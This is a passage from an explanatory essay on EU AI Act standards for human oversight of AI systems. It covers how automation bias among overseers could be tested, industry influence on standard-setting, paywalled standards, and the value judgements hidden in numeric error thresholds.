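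In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the decisions they should have. A company could also compare several designs, such as versions with different explanations. Experiments provide direct evidence, but they require specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. It is unclear whether a company would have to repeat the experiment after every software update or change of staff. Because a single study is often not enough for a firm conclusion, Langer and colleagues suggest that standards may need to draw on meta-analyses.

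They propose combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. But a bad checklist can also give a clear answer. For example, the answer to "Has the overseer been made aware of automation bias?" is yes for a recruiter who signed a form in January, even if the recruiter has accepted every label since. A better trigger for an experiment would be evidence from actual use, such as logs showing that recruiters almost never open a CV before rejecting the applicant.

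A standard could also use experiments to choose the items on its checklist. Suppose a provider finds that recruiters who read each CV before seeing its label, and handle at most twenty an hour, accept 25% of wrong labels, while those who see the label first and work twice as fast accept 60%. The standard could then let an auditor check only whether an employer's recruiters read CVs first and stay within the hourly limit. The provider would pay for the experiment once, and each customer would need only a short audit. The result would apply less well to an employer with much less experienced recruiters, so the checklist should also record whom the provider tested.

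Having no standard also causes problems. Langer and colleagues point out that small companies without a compliance department would not know whether they were obeying the law, and might give up on a useful system. Others could defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best possible one. The clause Laux and Ruschemeier propose would keep the requirements up to date by tying providers to the current state of research, but it would be hard to audit.

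### Industry influence

The people who write these standards do not answer to voters, and many may work for companies that will have to follow the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings. When the group asked for the affiliations in 2025, the responsible Commission department replied that it held no documents showing them.

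Providers would pay for any test that the standard required, so they have a reason to prefer a clause on automation bias that they can satisfy by issuing a notice. Nobody has shown that providers have weakened these clauses, but outsiders can hardly find out without minutes of the drafting meetings.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described standardisation as a private activity based on consensus and said it does not interfere with technical content as long as the result complies with the law. It named several checks: seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, the standards bodies must report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society, and Commission staff will assess each finished standard. Member States and the European Parliament can also object to a standard after its citation, and the Commission may then restrict or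 withdraw the citation.

According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), national standards bodies have already rejected one draft standard, on quality management, at its first vote. The draft drew 1,288 comments, and its editor had to propose a response to them before the standard could go ahead.

But pressure to finish has weakened some of the checks. In October 2025, the standards bodies asked for a small group of already active experts to complete six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also allowed a draft that wins its enquiry vote to be published without the usual final vote, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Faster work helps providers, who need the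 standards well before December 2027. ETUC reported that Commission officials blamed much of the delay on a shortage of technical expertise. Excluding industry's experts would make that shortage worse.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was only partly satisfied with the Commission's answers. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that important questions remained about the openness of the process, and asked for a meeting on whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness.

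### Paywalls

The AI Act is free to read, but the standards that specify its requirements usually cost money. DIN sells the draft on human oversight from €105.20, and the German edition of ISO/IEC 12792 costs at least €155.30, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2026). Standards bodies defend such prices because sales help fund their work. A provider will hardly notice the expense, but it is a bigger obstacle for a rejected applicant, a works council or a researcher who wants to know what "testing for automation bias" requires.

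Standards documents can sometimes be read without paying. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*, a British consultation page, has a link to read and comment on the draft. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The ruling did not settle whether the public may see agendas, minutes or lists of participants. It also gives little help in getting access to documents such as ISO/IEC 12792 that are not harmonised standards under the Act.

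### Value judgements in technical clauses

Some choices in a standard on automation bias are not technical. Suppose a clause required overseers to accept no more than 30% of a tool's wrong labels, and a provider tested two designs of a tool that is right 90% of the time.

| Per 1,000 applications | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted (out of 100) | 25 | 35 |
| Right labels rejected (out of 900) | 108 | 36 |
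| Wrong decisions | 133 | 71 |
| Meets the 30% limit? | Yes | No |

The clause would approve the design that leads to nearly twice as many wrong decisions. Design A is better only if accepting a wrong label does more than 7.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may hold for a tool that detects cancer but not for one that sorts CVs, yet the draft on oversight is meant for every sector. Fairness raises the same difficulty, as Langer and colleagues note, because no system can satisfy all of its several definitions at once.

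Defenders of standards can answer that someone has to make these choices, and without a standard each provider would make them alone and in private. A committee could also require providers to measure both kinds of error, publish the results and justify the balance they strike for the people affected, instead of setting the limit itself. An authority or a court could then disagree with the justification, which it cannot easily do with a number that the law presumes to be sufficient.
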